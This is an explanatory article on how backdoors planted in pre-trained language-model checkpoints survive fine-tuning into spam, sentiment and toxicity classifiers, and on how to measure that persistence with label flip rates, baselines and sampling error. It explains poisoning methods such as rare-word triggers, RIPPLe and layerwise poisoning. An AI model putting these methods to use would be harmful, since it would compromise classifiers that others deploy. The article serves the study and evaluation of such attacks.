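# Evaluating backdoor persistence in fine-tuned sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers

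## Poisoned checkpoints and clean fine-tuning

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule stored in the model's weights. The model behaves normally on ordinary text but gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or pattern. An attacker can plant a backdoor before anyone else uses the model. Most people who build a text classifier download a checkpoint, meaning a saved set of weights, and train it further on their own examples. If the checkpoint carries a backdoor, the finished classifier may carry it too, even if the user's own data were clean. Studies of backdoor persistence measure how often this happens.

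Developers usually get checkpoints from the website Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from the site up to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individual users or from groups with no clear geographic base. Building on a stranger's weights is therefore ordinary practice, though this figure does not measure how many of those models are unsafe.

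### From a general checkpoint to a spam filter

A company that wants to filter spam out of its customers' email might have a few thousand messages that its staff have labelled "spam" or "not spam", which is far too little text to teach a model English. So it starts from BERT, a Google model used in most of the early backdoor studies. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000), hid most of these, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. This stage, called pre-training, requires no labels, only text and a great deal of computing.

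The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights. It first looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Twelve layers then mix information between the tokens. A special token at the front of every input ends up as a summary of the whole text. To get a spam filter, the company adds one small output layer that turns this summary into two scores, one for "spam" and one for "not spam".

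The company then fine-tunes the model on its labelled emails. After each batch, it shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, using the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed. All 110 million weights can change, including the ones that came with the download. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors to fine-tune for any of their tasks.

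Suppose the attacker wants spam to get through. The attacker picks "cf", a letter pair that rarely occurs in ordinary English, as the trigger, and "not spam" as the target class, the label that emails containing the trigger should receive. The filter sends an email offering cheap pills to the spam folder, but sends the same email to the inbox if "cf" is inserted into one of its sentences. It classifies emails without the trigger as well as a filter without a backdoor does.

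### Poison, fine-tune, test

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) sets out the three-step sequence that later studies of language classifiers have followed.

To poison a checkpoint, the attacker starts with clean weights and a set of labelled emails. The attacker inserts "cf" into some of the emails, relabels those emails as "not spam", and trains the model on them together with the untouched emails. The untouched emails must include some spam, or the model would learn to label everything "not spam". The attacker then publishes the poisoned checkpoint, perhaps as a mirror of a well-known checkpoint or as a version specialised for some field.

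The company fine-tunes the checkpoint on its own clean emails. The attacker does not control this step and does not know the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) or the optimizer (the rule for making adjustments). Kurita and colleagues therefore define the attacker's goal in terms of the weights after fine-tuning. If FT(θ) denotes the weights produced by fine-tuning a checkpoint θ, the attacker wants a poisoned checkpoint θ_P for which FT(θ_P) assigns triggered emails to the target class. FT(θ_P) must also classify ordinary emails about as well as a filter built from the clean checkpoint, since a drop in performance might make the company suspicious.

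To test the fine-tuned filter, the evaluator inserts "cf" into spam that the model has not seen and measures the share it classifies as "not spam". Evaluators report this share, called the label flip rate, alongside accuracy on clean text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) still uses both measures to describe a backdoored question-answering model, but calls the first "attack success rate".

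In the published experiments, the same research team poisons the checkpoint, fine-tunes it and evaluates the result, so the evaluator knows the trigger. A real company would not know it, and ordinary testing would reveal it only by chance.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a nearly identical scenario, in which an online service supplies a spam filter to email products. The attacker does not know that the checkpoint will become a spam filter, and so cannot tie the trigger to "not spam" in advance. Instead, the attacker plants a task-agnostic backdoor, which ties the trigger to a fixed summary vector. Once the service is live, the attacker sends it test messages to learn which label the trigger now produces.

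### Poisoned datasets and finished models

The attacker could also poison a dataset instead of the weights, by adding emails that contain "cf" and are labeled "not spam" to a public spam collection. The company's own training would then create the backdoor. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor when the company starts training, and that training can only weaken it or leave it unchanged.

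The distinction is less clear when the poisoned text is in the pre-training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which 0.1 per cent of that data was poisoned, and tracks the backdoor through each later stage of training. The attacker in this case alters data rather than weights, but whether the backdoor lasts is again an open question.

A third possibility is that nobody retrains the model. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates "attacking final model", where the user deploys the download as it is, from "attacking pre-trained model with fine-tuning". A company that installs a ready-made spam filter is in the first setting, where the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training. A high label flip rate on a finished model is therefore weak evidence about how much of the backdoor would remain after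 the company's own fine-tuning.

The idea of testing a backdoor after retraining came from image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs, retrained the network on Swedish signs, and found that the trigger still reduced its accuracy. But they retrained only the last part of the network, as Shen and colleagues point out, whereas users of language models normally retrain all of it. Their result therefore left open whether a backdoor in a text classifier would survive retraining.

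### Why fine-tuning might erase a backdoor, and why it might not

Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, because the new training overwrites the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can remove a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues describe the conflict between poisoning and fine-tuning in terms of gradients. Where the gradients for the two oppose each other, every step that improves the spam filter also damages the backdoor.

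The opposing argument is that the backdoor survives fine-tuning because its trigger is rare. The model uses the embedding of "cf" only when "cf" is in the text. If none of the company's emails contains it, the gradient for its row of the embedding table is zero, and fine-tuning leaves the row as the attacker set it. A few stray occurrences would make the gradient small instead of zero. The clean data also contain no correctly labeled spam with "cf" in it, and only such examples would contradict the backdoor directly.

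This protects the backdoor less than it may seem to, because the embedding is only where the trigger enters the model. Every email also passes through the twelve layers between the embedding and the label, and fine-tuning does change those. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that changes in these layers can remove the backdoor even if the trigger's embedding stays intact.

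Whether a trigger survives fine-tuning may depend on its relevance to the task rather than its rarity. Kurita and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overwrite a common trigger such as "the". Shen and colleagues tested this with their task-agnostic attack on Amazon reviews, using nine trigger words and measuring how many copies of each it took to change a prediction. "The", which occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning texts, needed 1.72 copies on average, while "useful", which occurred 128 times, needed 3.46. In another model they used words that bear on sentiment. "Great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" 14.8, against 2.13 to 4.28 for neutral words. They guess that fine-tuning changes how the model treats the words the task depends on and leaves the others alone. The sentiment word "disappointed" needed only 2.58 copies, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by rarity alone. In the spam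 example, "cf" would be a durable trigger because it has nothing to do with spam, and "free" would probably be a poor one.

The same authors also replaced a poisoned model's embedding table with a clean one, and the backdoor still worked, so in their attack, at least, the backdoor is stored in the layers.

Whether a backdoor survives should also depend on how many of the model's weights fine-tuning changes, and on what data. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, contrast full fine-tuning, which can overwrite the poisoned weights directly, with LoRA, which often leaves the backdoor in place. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the downloaded weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When fine-tuning on other tasks made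 the model worse at its original sentiment task, the backdoor weakened too. When the researchers mixed in clean sentiment data to preserve the skill, the backdoor kept its full strength. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, and it can help preserve the weights that the backdoor uses.

### What the attacker knows

Most studies assume the attacker has some data, and Kurita and colleagues defined the two usual settings. Under full data knowledge, the attacker has the same emails the company will use for fine-tuning. This is realistic if the company uses a public dataset, and otherwise it gives an upper bound on how well the attack could do. Under domain shift, the attacker has only a proxy dataset, which has the same two labels but contains emails from other senders about other subjects. This is a modest assumption, since public datasets exist for many common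 tasks. Luong and Chen still use a proxy dataset in 2026, arguing that it is easier for an attacker to learn what a model is for than to obtain private data.

Even under domain shift, the attacker knows the company is building a spam filter. Yang and colleagues add a data-free setting, in which the attacker has only general text such as Wikipedia articles, but they tested it only on finished models, with no further fine-tuning.

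Four attacks recur in the results.

BadNet, named after the work on traffic signs, trains the checkpoint on a mix of clean examples and relabelled examples that contain the trigger. It serves as the baseline because it does not account for later fine-tuning.

RIPPLe, from Kurita and colleagues, adds a penalty to this training whenever the gradient of the poisoning loss opposes the expected gradient of the user's fine-tuning loss. Under domain shift, the attacker estimates the fine-tuning gradient from the proxy data.

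In RIPPLES, the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, then runs RIPPLe. In one spam dataset, the words for legitimate email included "thanks" and "attached".

Li and colleagues developed layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), which trains every layer of the model to respond to the trigger, whereas earlier attacks trained only on the final output. They reasoned that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, so a backdoor in the lower layers is more likely to last.

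### Three ways to release a backdoor

By 2022 there were enough different kinds of attack that comparisons had become muddled. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues) criticized researchers for comparing attackers with quite different powers, and proposed sorting attacks by what the attacker releases.

| Attacker releases | Attacker has access to | Company's next step |
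|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The task's training data, but not the model or its training | Trains a spam filter on the poisoned emails |
| A general pre-trained model | The model and its training, plus unlabelled text, but no task data | Fine-tunes the model on its own emails |
| A task-specific fine-tuned model | The model and its training, plus the task data or a proxy | Installs the spam filter as it is, or fine-tunes it again |

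Cui and colleagues rightly classify RIPPLES and LWP as attacks on task-specific fine-tuned models, although the papers that introduced them describe attacks on "pre-trained models". To plant a backdoor in a spam filter, the attacker trains the checkpoint on labelled emails, so a company that downloads it gets a model that has already learned much of the task. Before any fine-tuning, one BERT checkpoint that Luong and Chen poisoned on a set of reviews correctly classified 86 per cent of a different set. They argue that LoRA then makes only small adjustments because there is little left to learn, and that this is one reason the backdoor persists.

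## Label flip rate, clean accuracy and comparison with a clean model

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) treats label flip rate (LFR) and clean accuracy as the standard measures for text classification. Both are proportions, and they are easy to misread because their meaning depends on which texts the evaluator counts and what an unpoisoned model would have scored.

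### Counting flips

Li and colleagues give a formula for the LFR that works for any target class:

LFR = (triggered texts from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered texts from outside the target class)

Take the spam filter again, with "cf" as the trigger and "not spam" as the target class. The ten emails below are invented.

| Email | True label | Prediction without "cf" | Prediction with "cf" |
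|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | not spam |
| 2 | spam | spam | not spam |
| 3 | spam | spam | not spam |
| 4 | spam | spam | spam |
| 5 | spam | spam | spam |
| 6 | spam | not spam | not spam |
| 7 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 8 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 9 | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| 10 | not spam | spam | not spam |

Six of the emails are spam. With the trigger inserted, the filter lets four of them through (1, 2, 3 and 6), so the LFR is 4/6, or 67 per cent.

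The count excludes the four legitimate emails because "not spam" is the right answer for them. Including them would raise the rate to 8/10, but it would also raise the rate for a filter without a backdoor. An unpoisoned filter that ignored "cf" and repeated the predictions in the third column would get 1/6 on the spam but 4/10 on all ten emails, mostly for recognising legitimate mail.

The remaining sixth is email 6, which the formula counts as a flip even though the filter also passed it without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues describe LFR as the share of texts misclassified "due to the attack", but they calculate it over every text with the non-target label, including those the model already gets wrong. A stricter evaluator could count only the spam that the filter catches without the trigger, which gives 3/5 here. More often, evaluators measure the same rate on a clean model and compare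 the two.

### Clean accuracy and macro F1

Clean accuracy comes from the third column. The filter is right about eight of the ten emails, so its accuracy is 80 per cent.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much larger than the other. *Spam Detection Using BERT* (2022) reports 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones in Ling-Spam, a collection of messages from a linguistics mailing list. A filter that labelled every message "not spam" would be right 83 per cent of the time but catch no spam.

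Macro F1 penalises this. For each class, TP is the number of texts the model correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN is the number in the class that it misses. The class's F1 score is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), and macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores. In the invented table, the filter catches five spam emails, misses one and wrongly blocks one legitimate email, so F1 is 10/12, or 83 per cent, for spam and 6/8, or 75 per cent, for legitimate mail. Macro F1 is 79 per cent, close to the accuracy because the classes are similar in size. On Ling-Spam, the filter that always answers "not spam" has an F1 of 91 per cent for legitimate mail and zero for spam, so its macro F1 is 45 per cent, although its accuracy is 83 per cent.

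Kurita and colleagues report accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxicity and spam. Macro F1 makes sense for toxicity data, where offensive posts are usually a minority, and for imbalanced spam collections like Ling-Spam. It matters less for the Enron emails they used for spam fine-tuning, where the two classes are nearly equal in size. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) uses the same split of the Enron emails and reports an accuracy of 99.4 per cent, compared with a macro F1 of 99.0 for Kurita and colleagues' clean model.

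### How many texts are behind a percentage

LFR is estimated from a limited number of texts, and only those outside the target class count towards it. Most of these studies use SST-2 as their sentiment benchmark, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Many researchers use a version without public labels for the official test set, so they evaluate on the 872 development sentences instead. When the attacker wants positive predictions, as in the 2020 experiment, only the negative sentences count towards the LFR.

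A failed run in Kurita and colleagues' appendix lets us work out how many of the 872 sentences are negative. Training diverged, the LFR was 100 per cent, and accuracy fell to 50.9 per cent, which they describe as chance level. If a model calls every sentence positive, its accuracy equals the share of positive sentences. Only 444 out of 872 rounds to 50.9 per cent, which leaves 428 negative sentences. Their other results fit this count. For example, an LFR of 99.8 per cent is 427 out of 428.

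When the label flip rate (LFR) is measured on 428 sentences, each sentence accounts for 0.23 percentage points. A measured rate p on n texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95 per cent of the time. At an LFR of 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.4 points and the margin of error is 4.7 points either way. At 4.2 per cent, the clean model's rate in the same experiment, the margin is 1.9 points.

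The formula gives a margin of zero at 100 per cent, so a perfect score needs a different calculation. If the trigger failed on 0.7 per cent of negative sentences, it would still succeed on 428 in a row about one time in twenty. A perfect score on SST-2 therefore supports a true rate of roughly 99.3 per cent or more.

*UOR* (2023), which introduces a task-agnostic attack, lists its test set sizes, which makes the same calculation possible for spam. The spam counts below assume that each test set has the same class proportions as the full collection.

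| Test set | Texts | Outside the target class | One text is worth | Margin at an LFR of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 428 | 0.23 points | ±4.7 points |
| Enron | 6,000 | about 3,030 | 0.03 points | ±1.8 points |
| Ling-Spam | 580 | about 96 | 1.0 point | ±10 points |

Ling-Spam has two thirds as many test texts as SST-2, but fewer than a quarter as many count toward the label flip rate. A five-point difference between two attacks would be weak evidence on Ling-Spam that one works better, but strong evidence on Enron.

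Small differences in clean accuracy need the same caution. In the 2020 sentiment test, the clean model scored 92.9 per cent and RIPPLES 92.3, a difference of about five of the 872 sentences. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* sets aside 6,735 sentences from the SST-2 training data for evaluation because 872 seemed too few.

These margins cover only the choice of test texts. Fine-tuning adds further variation because the new output layer starts from random values and the examples arrive in random order. Kurita and colleagues repeated one sentiment attack five times with different random seeds and trigger positions, and the LFR was 100 per cent every time. Cui and colleagues averaged five runs for two task-agnostic attacks because the results varied so much between runs. A single run may be enough for an attack that always succeeds, but it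 is weak evidence for one that succeeds half the time.

### Reading the two numbers together

A broken model can have a high LFR. The diverged sentiment run had a perfect LFR because it classified every input as positive, with or without a trigger. Its low clean accuracy shows that the model was broken.

In the 2020 spam test, BadNet, the baseline attack, reached an LFR of 97.1 per cent when the attacker had the user's own data, but macro F1 on clean email was only 41.0, against 99.0 for the clean model. This filter may also have given every email the same label.

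A filter that labels every email "not spam" has an LFR of 100 per cent and an F1 of zero for spam. If q is the share of legitimate emails, its F1 for legitimate mail is 2q/(1 + q), so its macro F1 is q/(1 + q). By the count in *Spam Detection Using BERT*, 49.5 per cent of the Enron collection is legitimate mail. If the held-out emails have similar shares, the filter would have a macro F1 of about 33 per cent. Its macro F1 would reach 41.0 per cent only if 69.5 per cent of the held-out emails were legitimate, and its LFR would still be 100 per cent rather than 97.1.

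So the BadNet filter had probably collapsed almost completely. If it passed every legitimate email and caught only a share r of ordinary spam, its F1 for spam would be 2r/(1 + r), and its macro F1 would be 41.0 when r is about 0.08. Such a filter would let through 92 per cent of spam without the trigger and 97 per cent with it, so the backdoor would account for almost none of the LFR.

The two published numbers could also come from a filter that marked nearly everything as spam unless the trigger was present. If it caught all ordinary spam and passed only about 7 per cent of legitimate mail, macro F1 would again be 41.0. The trigger would then work very well, but the filter would block too much legitimate mail for any company to use. When the attacker had only Ling-Spam as a proxy, BadNet got the same macro F1 of 41.0 and an LFR of 97.3, which suggests that both filters gave nearly all ordinary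 email the same label, whether spam or legitimate.

The share of the same spam that the filter passes without the trigger would show which case applies, since it would be about 92 per cent in the first and close to zero in the second. Evaluators already have the predictions they need to calculate it. In either case BadNet failed as an attack, because Kurita and colleagues say that it did not retain clean performance, and the user would notice.

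A good clean score is just as uninformative without the LFR. In the same spam test, RIPPLe kept macro F1 at 98.8, but its LFR was 0.4 per cent, the same as the clean model's, so the spam filter was good but had no working backdoor. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how well backdoors in image models stay hidden, says researchers should not present a backdoor as stealthy when it hardly works, and recommends reporting clean accuracy and attack success together.

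Even together, the two numbers leave out how often innocent text sets off the backdoor, which the false-trigger rate measures.

### The clean-model baseline

A model without a backdoor can still misclassify a triggered text. It may have misclassified the original too, or the change to the text may have caused the error. The clean-model baseline is the LFR of an unpoisoned model on the same triggered texts. For a persistence test, the evaluator fine-tunes a clean copy of the checkpoint on the same data and with the same settings as the poisoned model before measuring this baseline.

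A clean model's label flip rate is usually low when the trigger is a rare word. Kurita and colleagues found rates of 4.2 per cent for sentiment, 7.3 per cent for toxicity and 0.4 per cent for spam. The clean sentiment model made about 62 errors on the 872 untriggered sentences, so the 18 triggered negative sentences it classified as positive are probably mostly ordinary mistakes.

The baseline also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, it rose to 6.3 per cent for sentiment and 13.9 per cent for toxicity. Li and colleagues, who used a still higher learning rate and made "negative" the target class, found a baseline of 8.9 per cent on SST-2. Their BadNet model scored 12.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the same data, only about three points above that baseline, so most of its score is not evidence of a surviving backdoor. A baseline taken from another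 paper or another learning rate could easily be off by more than three points.

When a trigger rewrites the whole text, the baseline can account for most of the result. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines two such attacks. (This is a different team from the Shen and colleagues who built the task-agnostic attack.) One attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger, and software paraphrases the text to fit it. The other uses a style, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare. Researchers had called these attacks stealthy because the triggered text contains no odd word like "cf", and had reported success rates above 90 per cent.

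Shen, Jiang and colleagues trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, and gave both the same triggered test texts. They poisoned datasets rather than checkpoints, so no later fine-tuning came into it, but the comparison works in the same way. For BERT on SST-2 they found:

| Trigger | LFR, clean model | LFR, poisoned model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
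| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Biblical style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Poetic style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Shakespearean style | 85.0% | 91.2% | 6.2 |
| Song-lyric style | 85.3% | 91.5% | 6.2 |

A clean model, trained without any trigger, flipped the labels of 80 to 85 per cent of texts in a changed style. On a hate-speech dataset, a clean BERT flipped 90.8 per cent of texts in the song-lyric style and a poisoned one flipped 90.9 per cent, so the poisoning made almost no difference to the flip rate.

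They propose reporting the difference, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |LFR of the poisoned model − LFR of the clean model|

Both rates come from the same triggered texts. (Their summary of ASRD for the style attack gives the biblical style's figures for all four styles, so the differences in the table above are calculated from the raw rates.) Cui and colleagues support the idea and also recommend reporting the attack's success against clean models.

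The subtraction clearly improves on a bare LFR, but one weakness is that the absolute value hides the direction of the difference, so it is better to keep the sign. In one of Kurita and colleagues' tests, on the XLNet model, RIPPLe scored 10.5 per cent after fine-tuning and the clean model scored 12.9. ASRD would be 2.4 points, even though no trace of the backdoor was left.

The other weakness is that the clean model's flip rate limits how much a backdoor can add. If the clean model already flips 80 per cent of the texts, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. The biblical style added 14.7 of the 20.0 points available, or 74 per cent, so the backdoor may be fairly strong despite the small increase. Shen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the style attack is much weaker than the sentence-structure attack, but their numbers show only that the high success rates are poor evidence of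 a strong backdoor. Measuring its strength would require triggered texts that a clean model still classifies correctly.

### Unusual text and changed meaning

Why would a clean model get four out of five rewritten sentences wrong? Shen, Jiang and colleagues give two causes.

Rewriting a text in another style can make it unlike anything in the training data, and the model then misclassifies it. One estimate of how often this happens is based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It puts 21.1 per cent of the style-changed SST-2 test texts outside the normal range. Even if the clean model flipped the labels of all these texts, they would explain only about a quarter of its flips in the poetic style.

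The rewriting can also change the meaning, so that the target label becomes the correct one. The team used an automatic method to find texts whose labels looked wrong, and then read them. One text that was supposed to be negative had become "this is the great work of polanski." A model that labels this positive is right, but the answer counts as a successful attack in the LFR. Such a flip would also be useless in practice, because someone trying to get a hostile review past a filter gains nothing if the trigger turns it into praise.

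The size of the effect is uncertain. Cui and colleagues ran a similar comparison while testing defences. They removed every poisoned example from the SST-2 training data, trained BERT on the rest, and measured the LFR on triggered texts. The LFR was 12.3 per cent for a rare word, 15.4 for an inserted sentence, 32.5 for sentence structure and 29.0 for biblical style. The figures for rare words and sentence structure are close to those of Shen, Jiang and colleagues, but the figure for biblical style is far below their 80 per cent. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The two teams may have produced their rewritten texts differently, and software that garbles more sentences would give a higher baseline. The two results show that the baseline for rewritten text is too high to ignore, and that one team's baseline can't stand in for another's, even with the same model, dataset and type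 of trigger.

Cui and colleagues also check directly whether triggered texts keep their original meaning. They compare each triggered text with its original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Identical texts would score 100. On SST-2, the average score was 93.0 for rare-word triggers, 83.8 for an inserted sentence, 66.5 for sentence-structure triggers and 59.4 for style triggers. The triggers that change the text most also tend to flip more labels in a clean model.

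Similarity is only a proxy for whether the true label is unchanged. Adding "not" to a short review changes few words but reverses its sentiment. The sentence inserted in Cui and colleagues' test, "I watch this 3D movie", lowers the similarity score but expresses no opinion. Low scores are therefore a reason to look at the texts, but labels can change even when scores are high.

People can judge the labels directly. *Kallima* (2022), which introduces an attack on training data, reports how often human annotators' labels for triggered texts agreed with the recorded labels. This method measures the right thing, but it is slow, and the sample for one setting had only 20 texts. At 50 per cent agreement, the margin of error for 20 texts is about 22 percentage points either way.

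These checks are very important when the trigger is a sentence, a paraphrase or a style, but they hardly matter for a single "cf" in an email, because adding those letters clearly doesn't make spam legitimate.

### Before and after fine-tuning

An LFR measured after fine-tuning shows how well the trigger works in the finished classifier, which is what the company and its customers care about, but it doesn't show how much of the backdoor the fine-tuning removed.

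On the Enron emails, for example, RIPPLe's LFR after fine-tuning was 0.4 per cent. Fine-tuning may have erased the backdoor, or the attack may never have planted one. The second explanation is plausible because Kurita and colleagues mention that the spam model did not learn the backdoor at all with their original settings, and that they had to weaken RIPPLe's penalty by a factor of 10,000. Measuring the LFR just before fine-tuning would have shown which explanation was correct. Without that measurement, the result is evidence that the attack failed, but it can't be used to judge whether fine-tuning removes backdoors.

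*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, the December 2025 study, makes both measurements and divides one by the other:

Persistence = (attack success rate after later fine-tuning) ÷ (attack success rate when the attacker implanted the backdoor)

A backdoor that works on 80 per cent of triggered texts at release and on 60 per cent after fine-tuning has a persistence of 75 per cent. The study fine-tunes each model in two rounds, first on clean data for the poisoned task and then on other tasks, and calculates persistence after each round by dividing the new rate by the original one.

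Persistence should be reported alongside the success rates used to calculate it, because a weak attack can have high persistence. BadEdit, an attack that edits the weights directly, worked on 53 per cent of triggered prompts at release in one model and on 52 per cent after both rounds, a persistence of 98 per cent. Another attack's success rate, in a smaller model, fell from 100 per cent to 91 per cent after the first round, so its persistence was lower, at 91 per cent, but it still worked far more often than BadEdit.

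Small samples also affect the ratio. Every success rate in the study is a whole number, which would fit a test on 100 prompts. The margin of error at 50 per cent would then be about 10 points, and a fall from 53 to 52 per cent would be a difference of one prompt. The study also records a rise from 53 to 54 per cent as a persistence of 100 per cent, so the ratio appears to be capped at that value.

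The study also does not report the attack success rate of a clean model. This probably doesn't matter for three of its four attacks, because the attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer, and an ordinary model would rarely refuse to classify a film review. It matters more for BadEdit, which used its original setup. If the attacker's target was one of the two sentiment labels, a success rate near 50 per cent is about what random guessing would produce, and a ratio near 100 per cent could simply mean that the model kept guessing.

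Subtracting the baseline b from both rates deals with this:

Adjusted persistence = (LFR after − b) ÷ (LFR before − b)

Li and colleagues found an LFR of 12.0 per cent for BadNet and 8.9 per cent for their clean model on SST-2. If a backdoor had an LFR of 100 per cent before fine-tuning and ended at 12.0 per cent, with 8.9 per cent as the baseline, the simple ratio would be 12 per cent and the adjusted ratio 3.4 per cent. Given the sampling error on about 428 sentences, the adjusted ratio would be effectively zero.

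The measurements before and after fine-tuning must also use the same triggered texts. Under domain shift, the attacker may test the poisoned checkpoint on film reviews while the user tests the fine-tuned model on product reviews. A drop between the two tests could then come from fine-tuning or from the change of subject.

A task-agnostic backdoor may have no LFR to measure before fine-tuning, because the general checkpoint has no output layer for "spam" and "not spam" and so can't flip a label. An evaluator could check whether the trigger produces the attacker's fixed summary vector before and after fine-tuning, but that is a different quantity from the LFR, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless.

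## The sentiment, toxicity and spam datasets

Researchers have run most persistence tests on ten public two-label datasets. The datasets differ in three ways that affect what a label flip rate means: how long the texts are, how much clean training they give the user's model, and how easily a classifier can guess the label from clues that have little to do with the task.

Most of the sizes and lengths below are from Cui and colleagues and from *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Yang is also the first author of the study on poisoned word embeddings. The clean scores are for BERT, except Ling-Spam's, which is for a much simpler filter.

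| Dataset | Texts | Number of texts | Average words | Class balance | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 9,613 | 19 | Nearly even | 92.9% accuracy |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 50,000 | 232 | Even | 93.5% accuracy |
| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses | about 598,000 | 136 | Even | 97.4% accuracy |
| Amazon | Product reviews | about 4 million | 79 | Even | 97.0% accuracy |
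| OffensEval | Tweets | 14,097 | 24 | About a third offensive | 80.2 macro F1 |
| Jigsaw 2018 | Wikipedia discussion comments | about 224,000 | 70 | About a tenth toxic | 80.8 macro F1 |
| Founta Twitter set | Tweets | about 87,000 | 17 | Over a third abusive or hateful | 93.9 macro F1 |
| HSOL | Tweets | 10,793 | 14 | Depends on which labels count as toxic | – |
| Enron | Emails | 33,716 | 328 | 51% spam | 99.0 macro F1 |
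| Ling-Spam | Mailing-list messages and spam | 2,893 | 695 | 17% spam | 97.1% accuracy |

### Reviews and ratings

The labels in the IMDb, Yelp and Amazon datasets come from the rating each reviewer gave, not from people reading the reviews. In IMDb, seven or more out of ten counts as positive and four or less as negative. The dataset leaves out reviews with ratings in between, which removes many of the hardest ones and helps explain the high clean scores. Using ratings makes it easy to label a lot of text, but it causes some errors, because a reviewer can give a film eight out of ten and then spend most of the review on its faults.

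Some IMDb reviews include the reviewer's score, which reveals the sentiment label. Kurita and colleagues used a simple word-counting classifier to pick the ten typical words that RIPPLES needs for each dataset, favouring common ones. The IMDb list has "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", but also "7", presumably because of these scores.

Studies do not always make clear which Amazon dataset they used. Kurita and colleagues and Yang and colleagues credit a 2007 paper by John Blitzer and others, whose labelled collection has a few thousand reviews. But Yang and colleagues count 4 million reviews, which matches the size of a collection that Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun released in 2015 with the Yelp dataset.

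SST-2, by contrast, has human labels. Its texts are sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, broken into phrases. Three paid raters scored each phrase from very negative to very positive, and SST-2 keeps the clearly positive and clearly negative ones. The raters saw the phrases without the rest of the review, so some labels are guesses about what the critic meant. Irony is also common. One negative sentence says that it takes talent to make a lifeless movie about such a heinous man. A fine-tuned BERT classifies it correctly, giving it a 0.1 per cent chance of being positive.

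### The two versions of SST-2

The sentence version of SST-2 has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, all with public labels. Cui and colleagues use this version. The other version is part of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that became a standard test for models like BERT. The GLUE version adds the labelled phrases to the training data, for a total of 67,349 texts, and its test labels are private. Both versions have the same 872 development sentences.

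This probably explains why papers disagree about the average length of an SST-2 text. Cui and colleagues give 19.2 words, and Kurita and colleagues give about 11. Kurita and colleagues probably averaged over GLUE's training data, which are mostly short phrases. The difference can't come from how the two papers count words, because Kurita and colleagues give the higher figure for OffensEval (32, against 24.3). They used their SST-2 average to choose one trigger word per text, but the sentences on which they measured the LFR are nearly twice as long.

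The choice of version matters even more for persistence, because it changes how many weight updates a backdoor has to survive. Kurita and colleagues fine-tune for three passes over the data in batches of 32, which comes to about 6,300 updates on the GLUE version and about 650 on the sentence version. The GLUE version gives almost ten times as many updates, although many of them repeat parts of the same sentences. Two LFRs reported "after fine-tuning on SST-2" can therefore follow very different amounts of fine-tuning. With the same settings, OffensEval gives only about 1,200 updates.

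The GLUE version also causes trouble when researchers hold out part of its training data for testing. The study of clean-label attacks set aside 6,735 of the 67,349 texts, almost exactly a tenth. If the split was random, many of the held-out texts are phrases from sentences that the model saw in training, or whole sentences whose phrases it saw. The larger test set reduces sampling error, but clean accuracy on it is probably too high. The sentence version's 1,821 test sentences avoid this problem. About half of them count towards the LFR, so the margin of error at an LFR of 50 per cent is 3.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the development sentences.

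### Offensive posts

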